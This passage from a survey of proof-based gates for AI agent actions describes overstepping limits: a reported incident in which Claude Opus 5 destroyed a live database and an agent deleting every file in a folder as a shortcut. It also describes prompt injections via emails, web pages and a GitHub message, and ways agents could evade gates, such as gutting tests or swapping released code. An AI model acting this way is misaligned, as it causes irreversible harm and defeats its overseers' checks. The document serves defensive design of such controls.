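| The checker accepts only true statements | A bug lets through a proof that 2,100 is less than 2,000 |
| The tool models include everything that can happen | A retried booking adds its price to the total twice |
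| The contract starts within its constraint, and the control step keeps it there | The contract starts with 2,300 euros already committed |
| The gate runs exactly what it checked | Someone changes 600 euros to 6,000 after the check |
| The records match the world | The payment provider charges 700 euros against a 600-euro limit |
| The constraint captures the protection that the parties want | The rooms are well rated but in three different cities |
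| The agent can affect the world only through the gate | The agent finds the passport file and emails it directly |

None of these assumptions concerns the agent's intentions. The last one still depends partly on the agent, because whether a sandbox holds depends partly on how good the agent inside it is at breaking out. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the assumptions don't depend on the agent at all.

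Other theorems deal with how the contract ends. The agency can collect its fee only if the agent has completed the job. If the contract has a deadline, either payment or the closing procedure has to start by then. But no theorem guarantees that the family gets its trip. An agent that never finds a proof complies with the contract but books nothing. An agent can also prove every booking safe and still be unable to finish the job, for instance because it spent 1,900 euros on the first two nights.

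The definitions and proofs are also available in Lean, so a computer can check that the theorems follow from the assumptions, but not that a real payment provider respects its limits. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest packaging each tool with its model and the arguments for its reliability, so that contracts with different budgets can share one payment tool.

They report no measurements of how useful the system is. The travel session is an illustration, and its proofs are only sketches. For a future evaluation, they propose measuring whether contracts capture what people want, whether agents can find proofs in time, and whether the system completes useful work at an acceptable cost. They would count completed tasks as well as violations and refusals, so that a gate couldn't score well by refusing everything.

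### Proving an action or proving a policy

A more familiar approach is to write a policy and prove that everything it permits is safe, but the author then has to consider every situation in advance. Ciliberto and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car. It is easy to state that the car must not crash, but much harder to list every situation in which braking or steering would cause a crash. When each action has its own proof, the agent has to consider only the situation it is in. But someone still has to model how the car and the surrounding traffic can move, which may be just as hard as writing the policy.

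They also argue that a fixed policy blocks some safe actions. Suppose a policy caps each of the three nights at 600 euros. This keeps the total within 2,000, but it blocks a trip that costs 900 euros for the first night and 500 for each of the others, a total of 1,900. An agent that proves separately that each booking is safe can make all three.

The paper supports this with a general result that, given the same tool models and the same view, no gate that is certain to be safe can allow a call whose proof obligation is false. The proof obligation therefore rules out only the calls it has to. As in Appel and Felten's scheme, the rules can also be too complex for any program to decide every case. A policy engine that must answer yes or no by itself will then refuse some safe calls that this gate could allow, given a proof. In practice, however, this gate also refuses safe calls whenever the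 agent fails to find a proof.

The travel contract doesn't show that proofs are necessary. An ordinary policy engine could add the price of each booking to the running total and compare the result with 2,000, and it would allow the same 900-500-500 trip. Ciliberto and colleagues accept that a policy engine can enforce the exact rule when someone has worked out the rule and a program can decide it. Both conditions are easy to meet for a budget. Their design is more useful when the agent can't see everything or the consequences of an action are hard to calculate.

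It also differs from Meijer's scheme, in which the agent writes a whole plan and a verifier approves it before any of it runs. A travel agent doesn't know the ratings or prices in advance, so its plan would need a branch for each possibility. An agent that proves one call at a time can look at a rating and then decide what to do. But whatever it reads can influence its next request, which Meijer's fixed plan prevents. Under the travel contract, a malicious email could persuade the agent to choose a worse hotel for 500 euros, and the gate would make the booking as long as the hotel had a rating of 7.

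### Conditions before and after an action

Hoare logic, which Tony Hoare introduced in 1969, describes a program by two conditions. If the precondition is true before the program runs, the postcondition will be true when it finishes. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* applies this to agents' actions. People write both conditions for each kind of action as yes-or-no tests in Lean. When the agent proposes an action, the gate tests the precondition, runs the action and then tests the postcondition. It records the result in an "action certificate". The certificates form a chain, in which each action must start from the state the previous one left.

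The agent doesn't have to find a proof in this design, because a program can decide each test. But only the precondition can stop an action. In an example from Meijer, a user asks an agent to delete two text files, and the agent takes a shortcut and deletes every text file in the folder. The postcondition "both files are gone" is true, so to catch the mistake it must also require that all other files are still there. Meijer's verifier would apply this test to the plan and reject it. A gate that tests the postcondition after the action would catch the mistake only after the files were deleted, unless the precondition had also ruled out the shortcut.

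Of the three designs in this section, only this one has been tested in an experiment. An agent running on the language model GPT-5 worked on five file-management tasks in a sandbox, with nine tools for reading, moving and deleting files. The original plan was to hide malicious instructions in the text the agent read, but GPT-5 ignored them more than 95% of the time, so 18 unsafe actions were inserted directly into the agent's work instead. This tested the gate alone, because the result no longer depended on whether the agent could be tricked.

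The gate blocked 12 of the 18 unsafe actions (67%), well short of the 95% target set in advance. A list of forbidden patterns blocked 5 (28%). The gate didn't block any of the six harmless but destructive actions in the test, such as permitted deletions. Six actions are too few to reliably measure how often it wrongly blocks them, because a gate that wrongly blocked a third of such actions would still allow all six about one time in eleven.

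All six misses came from the written conditions. Five were deletions in one attack, in which the agent tried to delete six files and the gate blocked only the last because the limit was five. The other was a move of a recently changed file, which the gate allowed because the rule for moving files had no condition on their age. The paper argues that the five permitted deletions shouldn't count as failures, which would make the result 12 out of 13. That is reasonable for this attack, since only the sixth deletion exceeded the limit. But more rigorous proofs would not have blocked any of the six misses, so a gate that used Proof-Carrying Contracts with the same conditions would have allowed them too.

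### Financial rules in Lean

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes a gate for agents that trade for financial firms. Before trading begins, compliance officers write their rules in ordinary English, for example that no trade may exceed 10% of the firm's available daily capital. Aristotle, an AI theorem prover made by Harmonic, translates the rules into Lean, and the system stores them. When an agent proposes a trade, another program combines the trade's details with current figures, such as the capital available, into a statement that the trade obeys the rules. The trade goes ahead only if Lean can verify a proof of that statement.

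As in Proof-Carrying Contracts, Rashie's gate forms the statement, and the check comes before the action. But the agent doesn't have to supply a proof, and the statement doesn't necessarily cover everything the trade could lead to. Suppose a firm has 100 million dollars available, and therefore a limit of 10 million, and its agent orders 50,000 Apple shares at the market price. At 199 dollars a share, the order comes to 9.95 million dollars and passes the check. If the price then rises to 201 dollars before the purchase, the firm spends 10.05 million and breaks its own rule. Rashie's gate would catch this only if the rule itself allowed for price changes. Under Proof-Carrying Contracts, the trading tool's model would have to include the possible prices, and the agent would have to prove the order stayed within the limit at all of them.

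Rashie expects each check to take about 5 microseconds. That figure comes from Amazon's tests of its policy language Cedar, which measured how long a Lean model of Cedar takes to evaluate an access request, not how long it takes to find or check a proof about a trade. Rashie also places the slow work of finding proofs in the set-up stage, before any trading. But nobody can prove that a particular trade is within the limit until the agent has proposed it, so some of the search must happen while the trade waits. Lean's automatic tools should find a proof quickly when the rule is a simple comparison of two numbers, but rules that depend on a firm's whole portfolio could take much longer.

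Translation is the main weakness that Rashie identifies. An attacker who could influence Aristotle might get it to translate a forbidden action into the Lean symbol for a permitted one. Lean would then verify a valid proof and let the action through. To prevent this, Rashie suggests a fixed table that links each financial term to one Lean symbol. The paper also recommends a trial period in which the system can't block anything, so that the firm can compare its verdicts with those of human reviewers and count the translation errors. This trial is the first of three stages in Rashie's plan for introducing the system, and the paper reports no results from any of them.

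## Evidence about facts and authority

Rashie's gate checks a trade against a figure for the firm's available capital. If that figure is wrong, the trade can break the limit even when the proof is valid. Every formal proof about an action depends on facts that no derivation can supply, such as that a file is temporary, an invoice is real or a manager approved a payment.

An agent can get such facts wrong even without an attacker. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported that the AI model Claude Opus 5 destroyed a database after mistaking the live system for the test one. Backups saved only part of the data. If a gate had required proof that the policy allowed the deletion, and the policy let agents wipe test databases, the agent could have given a valid proof from the false premise that this was the test database.

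*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) defines whether an agent's evidence settles a claim by considering every state of the world that could have produced what the agent has observed. The evidence entails the claim if it is true in all of those states, refutes it if it is true in none, and otherwise leaves it open. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel the reservation under a certain name, and a search finds two. The search refutes the request's assumption that there is only one. The agent may cancel once it has seen that only one reservation fits, once the user has said which one to cancel, or, if the cancellation can still be undone, once it has disclosed the doubt.

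A gate can apply the same test, but only to observations that the agent can't invent. It therefore needs certificates from other sources.

### Who issues certificates, and for what

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) bases its proposal on institutions such as medicine. Before a doctor can prescribe a controlled drug, separate authorities must vouch for the patient's record, the check for drug interactions and the doctor's licence. In the proposed system, an AI agent plans freely but has no power to carry out high-risk actions, and it passes on evidence supplied by others.

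Suppose a coding agent wants to release new software to customers:

1. The agent tells the gate what it wants to do. The gate returns a random identifier for this request and a list of the certificates it needs.
2. The agent collects certificates from the testing service, the code-review system and the security scanner. Each source signs its findings, the identifier and an expiry time with its own private key.
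3. The gate checks that every signature is genuine, every identifier matches, no certificate has expired and none is missing.
4. The gate applies the policy to the certified facts. The tests must have passed and must exercise at least 80% of the code, two reviewers must have approved, no review comment may be unresolved, and the scanner must have found no serious vulnerabilities.

The agent can't forge a certificate because it doesn't hold the sources' keys, and it can't reuse last week's test results because they carry a different identifier. But the identifier ties a certificate to a request, not necessarily to the right software. In Salfeld-Nebgen's example, the testing service's certificate records that the tests passed and how much code they covered, but not which version they tested. If the agent can choose what to submit, it could have one version tested and release another. The certificate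 should therefore include a cryptographic fingerprint of the code, and the gate should release only code with that fingerprint.

Expiry times guard against facts changing after they are checked. A medical licence can lapse between the check and the prescription, and a short expiry time makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Ciliberto and colleagues' proofs give stronger protection because they allow for changes between the check and the action, but they require a model of how the facts can change, and nobody has one for medical licences. For facts that can change suddenly, Salfeld-Nebgen recommends very short expiry times or another check immediately before the action.

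A signature shows who vouched for a fact but doesn't prove that the fact is true. Using several sources helps only if they are independent, and *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) points out that running them on separate machines doesn't guarantee independence. Someone upstream may still control their policies, updates, credentials or inputs. For example, a coding agent that can edit the tests can make them check nothing and still get a genuine certificate from an honest testing service.

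### Evidence from screens and web pages

For many facts, no authority can sign a certificate. A web-browsing agent has to work out from the page itself whether a button says "Pay" and whether the site belongs to the electricity company. In *Hallucination as Exploit*, Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026) designed "evidence-carrying multimodal agents" for this setting.

The assumed attacker controls part of what the agent sees, such as a web page or an invoice, but not the user's instruction, the policy or the tools. The attacker can plant a command, as in Meijer's email example, or a false fact. For instance, the attacker can make a page look like an official site and wait for the agent to draw the harmful conclusion. Filters that look for planted commands will not flag such a page.

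In this design, nothing the AI model writes counts as evidence. Three simpler programs examine what the agent sees: one reads the page's code, one reads the text in the screenshot, and one reads the accessibility tree, a description of the page that browsers provide for screen readers. The programs issue certificates, each of which records the type of fact, its value, its place on the page, its source, the program that checked it, a confidence score, the time and a trust label. A certificate might record, with confidence 0.93, that the words "Pay Vendor A" appear on the screen, and label them as untrusted. This is evidence that the words are there, but not that the user wants to pay Vendor A.

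Each type of action has a fixed list of facts that need certificates. For a click, the button must exist at that position, match the task and come from a safe source. For an email, the recipient must be trusted, the text must reflect what the user wanted, and any attachment must be allowed. The gate runs the action only if it has an acceptable certificate for every listed fact. If evidence is missing but the action is reversible, the gate asks the user. If evidence contradicts the action or a required source label is missing, the gate blocks the action.

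Zhang and colleagues give an upper bound on the probability that an unsupported claim gets an action *a* through the gate:

Pr(wrongly allowed) ≤ δ_schema(*a*) + δ_impl(*a*) + Σ ε_*p*

Here δ_schema is the probability that the list omits a fact that matters, and δ_impl is the probability that a bug lets the action bypass the gate. For each unsupported fact *p* on the list, ε_*p* is the probability that the programs certify it anyway. If an email has two unsupported facts with error rates of 1% each, the list is incomplete with probability 2%, and such a bug has probability 0.5%, the bound is 4.5%. This is cautious because the bound adds the two 1% error rates, although the programs would have to falsely certify both facts for the email to pass the gate, which has a probability of at most 1%.

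The experiments tested the gate and the evidence separately. In the first test, GPT-5.4, a model from early 2026, proposed actions for 7,488 tasks from six public benchmarks. The experimenters supplied certificates that were assumed to be correct, so this test checked only the gate's logic. In the other tests, the programs had to derive the certificates from pages and documents.

| Test | Unsafe actions | Allowed | 95% upper bound on the rate | Harmless tasks completed |
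|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal certificates | 4,805 | 0 | 0.08% | 100% |
| Content-derived, end to end | 140 | 0 | 2.67% | 100% |
| Content-derived, live browser | 85 | 0 | 4.3% | 85.7% |

The upper bounds matter because a short run of successes can be luck. A gate that let through 2% of unsafe actions would still block 140 in a row about one time in seventeen. The 0.08% figure is the most impressive but the least informative about real use, since real certificates can be wrong. In the live browser, the gate referred five of the 35 harmless actions to the user because it could not verify the site.

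With ideal certificates, a model given only safety instructions carried out 58% of the unsafe actions. When the model could write its own certificates, it carried out all of the unsafe actions, even though the gate still required a certificate for every fact.

Zhang and colleagues also attacked the programs that issue the certificates. At first, 15% of 1,500 attacks got past the gate. After four fixes, none of 1,700 did, which gives an upper bound of 0.22% on the success rate. But these were 100 variations on each of 17 kinds of attack, so the bound doesn't cover other kinds. Four of the five kinds aimed at the program that reads the accessibility tree still fooled it every time, and the gate blocked them only because it also checked the other programs. When an attack fooled two unprotected programs at once, all 100 attempts succeeded.

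One worry is that whoever writes a web page controls its code, appearance and accessibility tree. The design ultimately depends on facts from outside the page: the user's instruction, the browser's record of the site's address and lists of approved sites.

The comparison with AI judges is good evidence for supplying trust labels, but weaker evidence that a judge with the same labels would fail. The gate received these labels, while the judges had to infer from text which content to trust. GPT-5.4, asked to decide whether each action was safe, approved 99% of the unsafe actions and 85% of the harmless ones, so it wasn't telling them apart. Four improved versions, which for instance checked each required fact in turn or reconsidered their verdict, approved between 79% and 91% of the unsafe actions. The version that approved the fewest unsafe actions approved only 71% of the harmless ones.

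A judge modelled on Progent, a system that restricts what agents may do, did much better. It blocked all 40 ordinary unsafe actions, but allowed seven of 30 designed to fool it (23.3%, with an upper bound of 40.9%). In most of the seven, the user had named an untrusted site, for example by asking to pay a bill at "edison-billing.com". The certificate gate blocked all 30 because the sites were not on its approved list. It would also block a payment to a genuine biller that nobody had added to the list.

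### Deleting and sending in three possible worlds

Sometimes the evidence doesn't settle a fact, but another check could. In *SafeCommit*, Akewar and Ranjan (2026) built a gate for agents that rely on stored memories, which may be out of date or planted by an attacker. The gate lists the possible states of the world, or "worlds", that fit the evidence, and certifies an action only if it is safe in all of them.

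In their example, a user asks an agent to delete some temporary files and send a note to say that the job is done. The agent's memory contains a directory that is safe to delete and an approved address for the note. Both records may be wrong, which leaves three worlds:

| Possible world | Is deletion safe? | Is sending safe? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The directory is temporary and the address is valid | Yes | Yes |
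| 2. The directory now holds shared results | No | Yes |
| 3. The address is out of date or planted | Not specified | No |

The gate cannot certify either action while all three worlds remain possible, because world 2 rules out deletion and world 3 rules out sending. Asking the agent whether it is sure would not help.

Suppose the agent looks up the address and finds that it is still approved, which eliminates world 3. Sending is safe in both remaining worlds, so the gate can certify it. World 2 still blocks deletion, so the agent must also check who owns the directory and whether its path is a link to somewhere else. If the directory is an ordinary temporary one, only world 1 remains and the gate can certify deletion too. If it holds shared results, deletion stays blocked.

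The certificate for sending covers only the address. If the agent sent its note before deleting the files, the note would be false, and a gate that defined safe sending as sending to an approved address would not detect the error.

SafeCommit scores how poorly each world fits the evidence and discards those that score above a cut-off. It sets the cut-off using past cases in which the truth is known, so that it discards the true world with probability at most α. It might also fail to list the true world, with probability β. For instance, another program may still be writing to the directory, which none of the three worlds allows for. An unsafe action can pass only if the true world is missing, so the probability that one passes is at most α + β.

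Akewar and Ranjan tested this in a simulation with α set to 5% and β to zero. An agent that acted on the most plausible world took an unsafe action in 41.2% of cases. SafeCommit reduced this to 2.6% and completed 97.4% of tasks, with an average of 0.55 checks per task. When the simulation left the true world off the list of possible worlds about 10% of the time, the unsafe rate rose to 10.1%, because calibration cannot add a missing world.

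The simulated checks always gave correct answers, and the simulation specified which actions were safe in each world. The results therefore support the mathematics but are little evidence of how well a real agent would list the possibilities. The calibration also assumes that new cases resemble old ones, but an attacker can deliberately create cases that don't. Even if everything works, the guarantee applies only to a single action. If each action had an independent 5% risk of being unsafe, an agent that took 20 actions would have a 64% chance of taking at least one unsafe action.

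### Signed mandates and delegation

Some of the facts a gate needs are about permission. A mandate is a signed statement of what an agent may do on someone's behalf. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) models it on the contract of mandate in Italian civil law, under which one person acts in another's name. The mandate names the person or organisation giving the authority, the agent, the tools it may use, the limits on each tool, the conditions, the period of validity and the rules for passing authority on.

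Suppose the shop's manager signs a mandate for one day. The agent may automatically make refunds of up to 500 dollars each, to a total of 2,000 dollars. It may also make refunds of up to 3,000 dollars if the manager confirms each one. The 2,500-dollar laptop refund needs confirmation. If the agent made 125 refunds of 20 dollars instead, the first hundred would reach the 2,000-dollar total, and the manager would have to confirm the rest. The gate blocks any call that fits neither permission, and no AI model takes part in the decision.

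An agent may pass some of its authority to another agent if the mandate allows it. The second mandate can't add tools, loosen conditions, last longer or turn a refund that needs confirmation into an automatic one. The gate checks every signature and every step in the chain, so no single agent can have more authority than the agent that delegated to it. Totals are harder to control. If the shop's agent gives three helpers a limit of $2,000 each, no helper exceeds the original limit, but together they can pay out $6,000 unless they share a running total. Racioppi lists the interaction between totals and delegation as an open design question.

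Authority must also end when the person who gave it withdraws it. Racioppi's gate blocks actions if its list of withdrawn mandates is too old. *NAQD Env* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI models detect when an action has lost its justification, sensibly extends withdrawal to delegated authority. If an agent loses its authority, any helper that got its authority from that agent loses it too, but a second agent that got its authority directly from the principal keeps it.

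Few agents work this way now. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools, which found that 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens. Anyone who copies these can use them. Ganesan proposes keeping an agent's keys in secure hardware and having a person sign its mandate with a passkey, a login credential that a phone can protect with a fingerprint. For a high-risk action, the person's phone shows a summary and signs a cryptographic hash of the complete request, so the approval works only once and only for that request. The summary is the weak point, because the signature also covers anything the summary leaves out.

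Neither system has been fully built, and common standards are missing. *Agent Authorization Envelope* (2026), a draft internet standard, notes that no current Internet Engineering Task Force standard covers mandates that combine spending caps, lists of allowed actions and expiry times. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, adds that existing credentials were designed for one organisation and a few steps of delegation, so they work poorly when agents in different companies pass authority along.

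### Authorized actions can be unsafe

A valid mandate proves that someone allowed an action, but the action may still be harmful. Ganesan describes a 2025 attack in which a malicious message in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. The agent's access token covered every repository the user could reach, so the agent would have passed a check of its authority.

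Stronger proof of identity wouldn't have helped either. *Attested Agent Payment Authorization* (2026) points out that a key works just as well for a compromised agent as for an honest one. A narrower mandate would have limited the damage to the repositories it covered, but a mandate allows bad actions as well as good ones within its limits. Racioppi accepts this, writing that the constraints bound "*authority*, not *judgment*".

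An agent can also lack permission for an action even when every fact about it is certified. For example, it might pay a genuine invoice for the right amount on the due date, but from an account nobody has allowed it to use. *NAQD Env* therefore separates evidential premises, which concern facts, from authorizational premises, which concern permission, and a gate should require both.

Evidence about facts and authority together still doesn't show that an action serves its proper purpose. Salfeld-Nebgen gives the example of a doctor who follows every procedure to prescribe a drug for an illegitimate reason. An agent could similarly divide a harmful plan into steps that are each authorized and supported by true certificates. To stop this, the policy would have to cover the combined effect of the steps, as the travel contract's budget does for bookings.

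### Cryptographic certificates of validity

Certificates and mandates can expose private information, such as a customer's payment record. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes a way for an agent to prove that an action meets a policy without revealing the private data behind the proof. The agent can produce this certificate itself, so it is closer to a formal proof than to a warehouse's signed scan.

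The method turns the policy into arithmetic in which zero means true and any positive number means false. "*x* equals *y*" becomes (*x* − *y*)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Suppose a refund *r* must equal the price paid *p*, and the return status *s* must be 1. The policy becomes:

(*r* − *p*)² + (*s* − 1)² = 0

The left side is zero for a $2,500 refund on a returned $2,500 laptop. It is 10,000 for a $2,600 refund on the same laptop, so that refund fails.

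A compiler produces an expression R of this kind from the policy and the proposed action. The agent then uses cryptography to produce a short proof that it knows private data *w* for which R(public data, *w*) = 0. The certificate contains this proof, the action, the public data, and identifiers for the policy, the compiler version and the approved checking key. The gate can check the proof without seeing *w* or repeating the agent's calculations. Unlike a Lean proof, this kind of proof depends on cryptographic assumptions, and there is a small chance that a false one will pass.

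The proof shows that some suitable *w* exists, but *w* may still be false. If the return status is part of the private data and the agent can choose it, the agent can set *s* to 1 and prove that a laptop still in the customer's house has been returned. The policy must therefore also require a valid warehouse signature on the return status, though cryptography can still hide the scan from the gate.

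Gabbay also warns that a certificate doesn't prove that the policy is wise or that the compiler is free of bugs. The paper works out the logic but reports no tests on agents. It is still an open question how long the proofs would take to produce.

### When "proof" means a record

*Proof-carrying* can also have a much looser meaning. In *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, Wang (2026) uses "proof" for a structured record that someone can later replay and check for changes. The system decides whether an action may proceed, opens a record for it, notes the agent's assumptions, obtains any required approval and records the outcome. The record also includes where the action sends data, whose account it uses and whether the approval could have stopped the action.

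These records help an investigator find out who approved an action and why. But nobody has to certify the recorded assumptions that the agent relied on. If Claude Opus 5 had recorded "this is the test database", the record would have explained the deletion without preventing it. In some set-ups the system receives its information only after the agent has acted, so it can't block the action.

Wang tested the system on 96 recorded cases, made by running 24 scenarios in four kinds of agent software. For each case, it had to allow the action, simulate it first, require approval or block it. It chose correctly in all of them, while a set of fixed rules did so in 58.3% and a simple risk score in 37.5%. Without information about where data was going and whose account was in use, the system's accuracy fell to 87.5%. Removing the part that protects records from tampering didn't change its decisions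 but made the records unreliable.

The perfect score is weak evidence. The scenarios, the thresholds and the weights behind the risk score are not public, and the benchmark belongs to the same project as the system. The 96 traces may also amount to only 24 separate tests. Every reported accuracy is a multiple of 1/24, as it would be if each scenario gave the same result in all four kinds of software. On average, the system had only 51.6% of the expected records from the software running the agents, partly because some of that software could report only after the action.

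## Where the check sits and which actions it covers

A gate can block an action only if it sits between the agent and the action's effect. Wang's system sometimes did not sit there. The designer has to decide which actions need a justification and make sure that none of them can happen without passing the gate.

### Which actions are consequential

Most sorting schemes start with whether an action can be undone. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) sorts tools into three tiers. Low-risk tools only read, search or summarize. Medium-risk tools make reversible changes to the user's own data, such as moving a file or drafting an email. High-risk tools make irreversible changes, have effects that outsiders can see, or transfer something of value. This tier includes sending email, deleting, sharing files and moving money.

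These tiers are easy to audit, but they are too coarse to show which calls need a justification. A refund tool is in the high tier whether it pays 20 dollars or 2,500. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives each tool a base severity and then scales it by details of the call, such as the amount or the number of records. It also distinguishes reversible actions from those that can only be compensated for. A shop can restore a deleted draft, but if it charges the wrong customer, it can only refund the money and apologize.

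It makes sense to consider reversibility and size together, because what matters is the loss that remains after people have undone what they can. For the shop's agent, the sorting might look like this:

| Action | Loss that remains if it was a mistake | Who bears it | Justification needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply | None | Nobody | No |
| Refund 20 dollars | Up to 20 dollars | The shop | No, but it counts towards a total |
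| Refund 2,500 dollars | Up to 2,500 dollars | The shop | Yes |
| Delete an order that has a backup | A few minutes' work | The shop | No |
| Delete an order that has no backup | The whole record | The shop and the customer | Yes |
| Send a customer's address to another company | The customer's privacy | The customer | Yes |

Both deletions use the same tool, so the gate has to check whether a backup exists. Claude Opus 5's destruction of the database shows that the gate can't rely on the agent's belief about this. If the gate can't determine whether there is a backup, or nobody has classified the tool, default-deny implies that the action needs a justification.

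The threshold for requiring a justification should be lower when the loss would fall on outsiders. If a shop's agent leaks a customer's address, the customer never agreed to bear the agent's mistakes, and the harm won't appear in the shop's accounts.

Reading sensitive data changes nothing by itself, but it makes later actions riskier. *SafetyDrift* (2026) tracks the most sensitive data an agent has read on a five-step scale from none to credentials, and the level never falls during a run. It also tracks the most powerful kind of tool the agent has used and whether its actions so far can be undone. A gate could use such a scale to require stronger justification from an agent that has read a password, even for sending a message that looks harmless.

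The simulation in *CASEL* suggests that the chance of an error is a poor guide to which actions to check. It compared several rules for deciding which actions to verify, try in a sandbox or send to a person, all with the same computing budget. With no checks, 32.8% of runs included a seriously harmful error. Ranking actions by the chance of error reduced this to 14.8%, while ranking them by how bad an error would be reduced it to 4.4%. Part of the difference comes from the set-up, because twice as many actions went to a person under the harm ranking, and the simulation assumed that people remove 96% of errors. Even so, ranking by harm is more practical for a gate because it doesn't require an estimate of the agent's reliability.

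### Grading the requirement

With a single threshold of 500 dollars, the gate treats a 501-dollar refund and a million-dollar transfer the same way. *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026) proposes several ordered levels instead. It is an Internet-Draft from August 2026, a type of working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. It is one person's proposal, not a standard, and it expires in February 2027.

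Under the proposal, a system gets a risk score for an action before it runs, uses the score to set the required level of assurance, and lets the action proceed only if the agent has met that level. For most actions, the levels range from letting the agent act alone, to having it prepare a draft for a person to confirm, to making it wait for a person's authorization. The shop could adapt this by requiring nothing for small refunds, a warehouse certificate for larger ones, and both the certificate and a manager's signature for the largest.

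The draft leaves open how to calculate the risk score and how to turn it into a level, so two systems could both follow it yet treat the same refund differently. It would mainly standardize the record of each decision: the score, the level required, the evidence, and whether the check came before the action. Zagarella also warns that anyone who can lower the risk score can weaken the check without triggering a refusal.

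An optional part of the draft adjusts the level to the agent's record. The level rises quickly after failed checks and falls slowly after a long run of successes. The draft is inconsistent about what triggers a rise. In one passage, a single failure must raise the level, but in another, the level rises only when the pass rate drops below a threshold, which one failure in 100 checks might not cause.

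A good record is also weak evidence about rare, large actions. An agent that has handled 500 small refunds correctly hasn't shown that it can handle a $50,000 payment. The draft adjusts the level separately for each class of action, so the classes need to be narrow. A designer who follows "no proof, no action" would also set a minimum level, so that a good record never exempts a consequential action from justification.

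### Small payments and running totals

Suppose a firm lets its agent pay any invoice of up to 1,000 euros without a justification. The agent could then pay 60 invoices of 900 euros each in one week, a total of 54,000 euros, without having to justify any of them.

The gate can prevent this by keeping a running total, like the one in the shop manager's mandate. Let *T* be the amount the agent has paid without justification this week, and *v* the next payment. The gate lets the payment through without a justification only if *v* ≤ 1,000 and *T* + *v* ≤ 5,000. After five payments of 900 euros, *T* is 4,500. The sixth would bring it to 5,400, so the gate requires a justification for that payment and for the 54 that follow. The firm can lose at most 5,000 euros that week through unjustified payments, however many the agent attempts.

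The total has to match the loss that the firm wants to limit. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of a daily cap on transfers to any one recipient. This limits how much one dishonest supplier can gain, but it may not stop the 60 invoices if they come from 60 suppliers, because none of them gets more than 900 euros. The firm therefore needs an overall total as well. If that total resets every Monday, the agent could pay 5,000 euros on Sunday and another 5,000 the next day. A firm that can't afford to lose more than 5,000 euros in any seven days should instead count payments over the previous seven days.

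Other harms accumulate in the same way. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that keeps restarting a service. Each restart is permitted, but together the restarts keep the service unavailable. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) gives the example of many small database queries that together expose records nobody meant to release. A gate could count restarts per hour or the number of different customers whose records the agent has read.

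Du and colleagues' system, RATION, checks each tool call against limits on single actions and on totals. It strictly enforces totals that the user states, such as "at most three emails". It also limits the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something and the amount of text processed, each at a level that 95% of past harmless runs stayed within. When an agent is about to exceed one of these 95% limits, RATION prompts it to reconsider and raises the limit by half. A limit of 20 calls becomes 30 and then 45, so a persistent agent can continue, though more slowly.

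RATION reduced the success rate of attacks from 38.7% to 16.5% on the hardest of four benchmarks and to at most 1.4% on the other three. It also blocks unapproved tools and recipients, so these figures don't show how much of the reduction came from the totals.

Running totals are less reliable when they add up estimates, because such a total limits expected harm only if the estimates are never too low. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) gives a whole workflow a safety budget and compares the estimated risk of each step with what remains. If a step would exceed the budget, the system looks for a different action. The *CASEL* simulation also tested a budget, which added up the estimated harm of unchecked actions. With the same amount of computing, the share of runs with a seriously harmful error rose from 7.0% to 11.8%, because once the budget was full, the system used its checks on low-risk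 actions late in the run. The invoice total is a more reliable limit on losses because it adds up the exact amounts, in euros, that the gate has let through.

### Every route to the effect

A check on the payment tool gives little protection if the agent can also pay in some other way. Saltzer and Schroeder stated the principle of complete mediation for access to files and other objects. Applied to a gate, it means that every route to a covered effect must pass through the check. The designer should therefore start with the effect and identify every tool that can produce it.

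*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) discusses a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The rule works only if its definition of "send" includes every way of sending, and some of these may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) lists places where an agent's output can take effect: file operations, shell commands, network requests, code changes, stored memories, requests to other agents and software installation. Each needs an entry point where actions are checked, and a test that every other route is closed. For payments, a simple solution is to give only the gate the payment provider's key, so that the provider refuses any request that hasn't come through the gate.

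The program that decides which actions to check needs protection too. Schneider notes that a monitor can save time by skipping steps that wouldn't change its state, but anyone who corrupts the filter that selects those steps can defeat the monitor.

The gate must also run exactly what it approved. Checking that the action's text hasn't changed is not enough, because the same patch (a set of edits to a program) can have different effects on different versions of the program. In Santos-Grueiro's system, the approval therefore covers the effect itself, including which files change and their contents before and after. The system combines the action, the account it uses, the state of the target, the policy version and the evidence into one record and computes a fingerprint of it. As with Ganesan's phone approvals, the approval works once and only for that fingerprint, so any later change to the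 record stops the action.

The system also requires separate authority to take the action. An error log may correctly identify the file that needs fixing, but the agent still needs permission to change the file or to try again after a failure.

In 400 runs with a coding agent, Santos-Grueiro observed no action that ran without matching authority. The agent safely completed 231 tasks (58%). In 73 runs the system couldn't interpret the agent's output as a valid action, in 61 the proposed effect had no authorization, and in 35 an authorized change ran but didn't complete the task.

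### What a gate can enforce

Even a gate that checks every action can enforce only certain kinds of rule. Schneider studied monitors that track a program's steps and halt it when it is about to break a policy. The main result is that these monitors can enforce only "safety properties", which are roughly policies that something bad must never happen.

To state this exactly, let *P* be the set of runs that the policy allows, σ a run, and σ[..*i*] its first *i* steps. *P* is a safety property if, for every σ:

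σ ∉ *P* → ∃*i* ∀τ: σ[..*i*]τ ∉ *P*

In words, every run that breaks the policy reaches a point after which no continuation τ can put things right.

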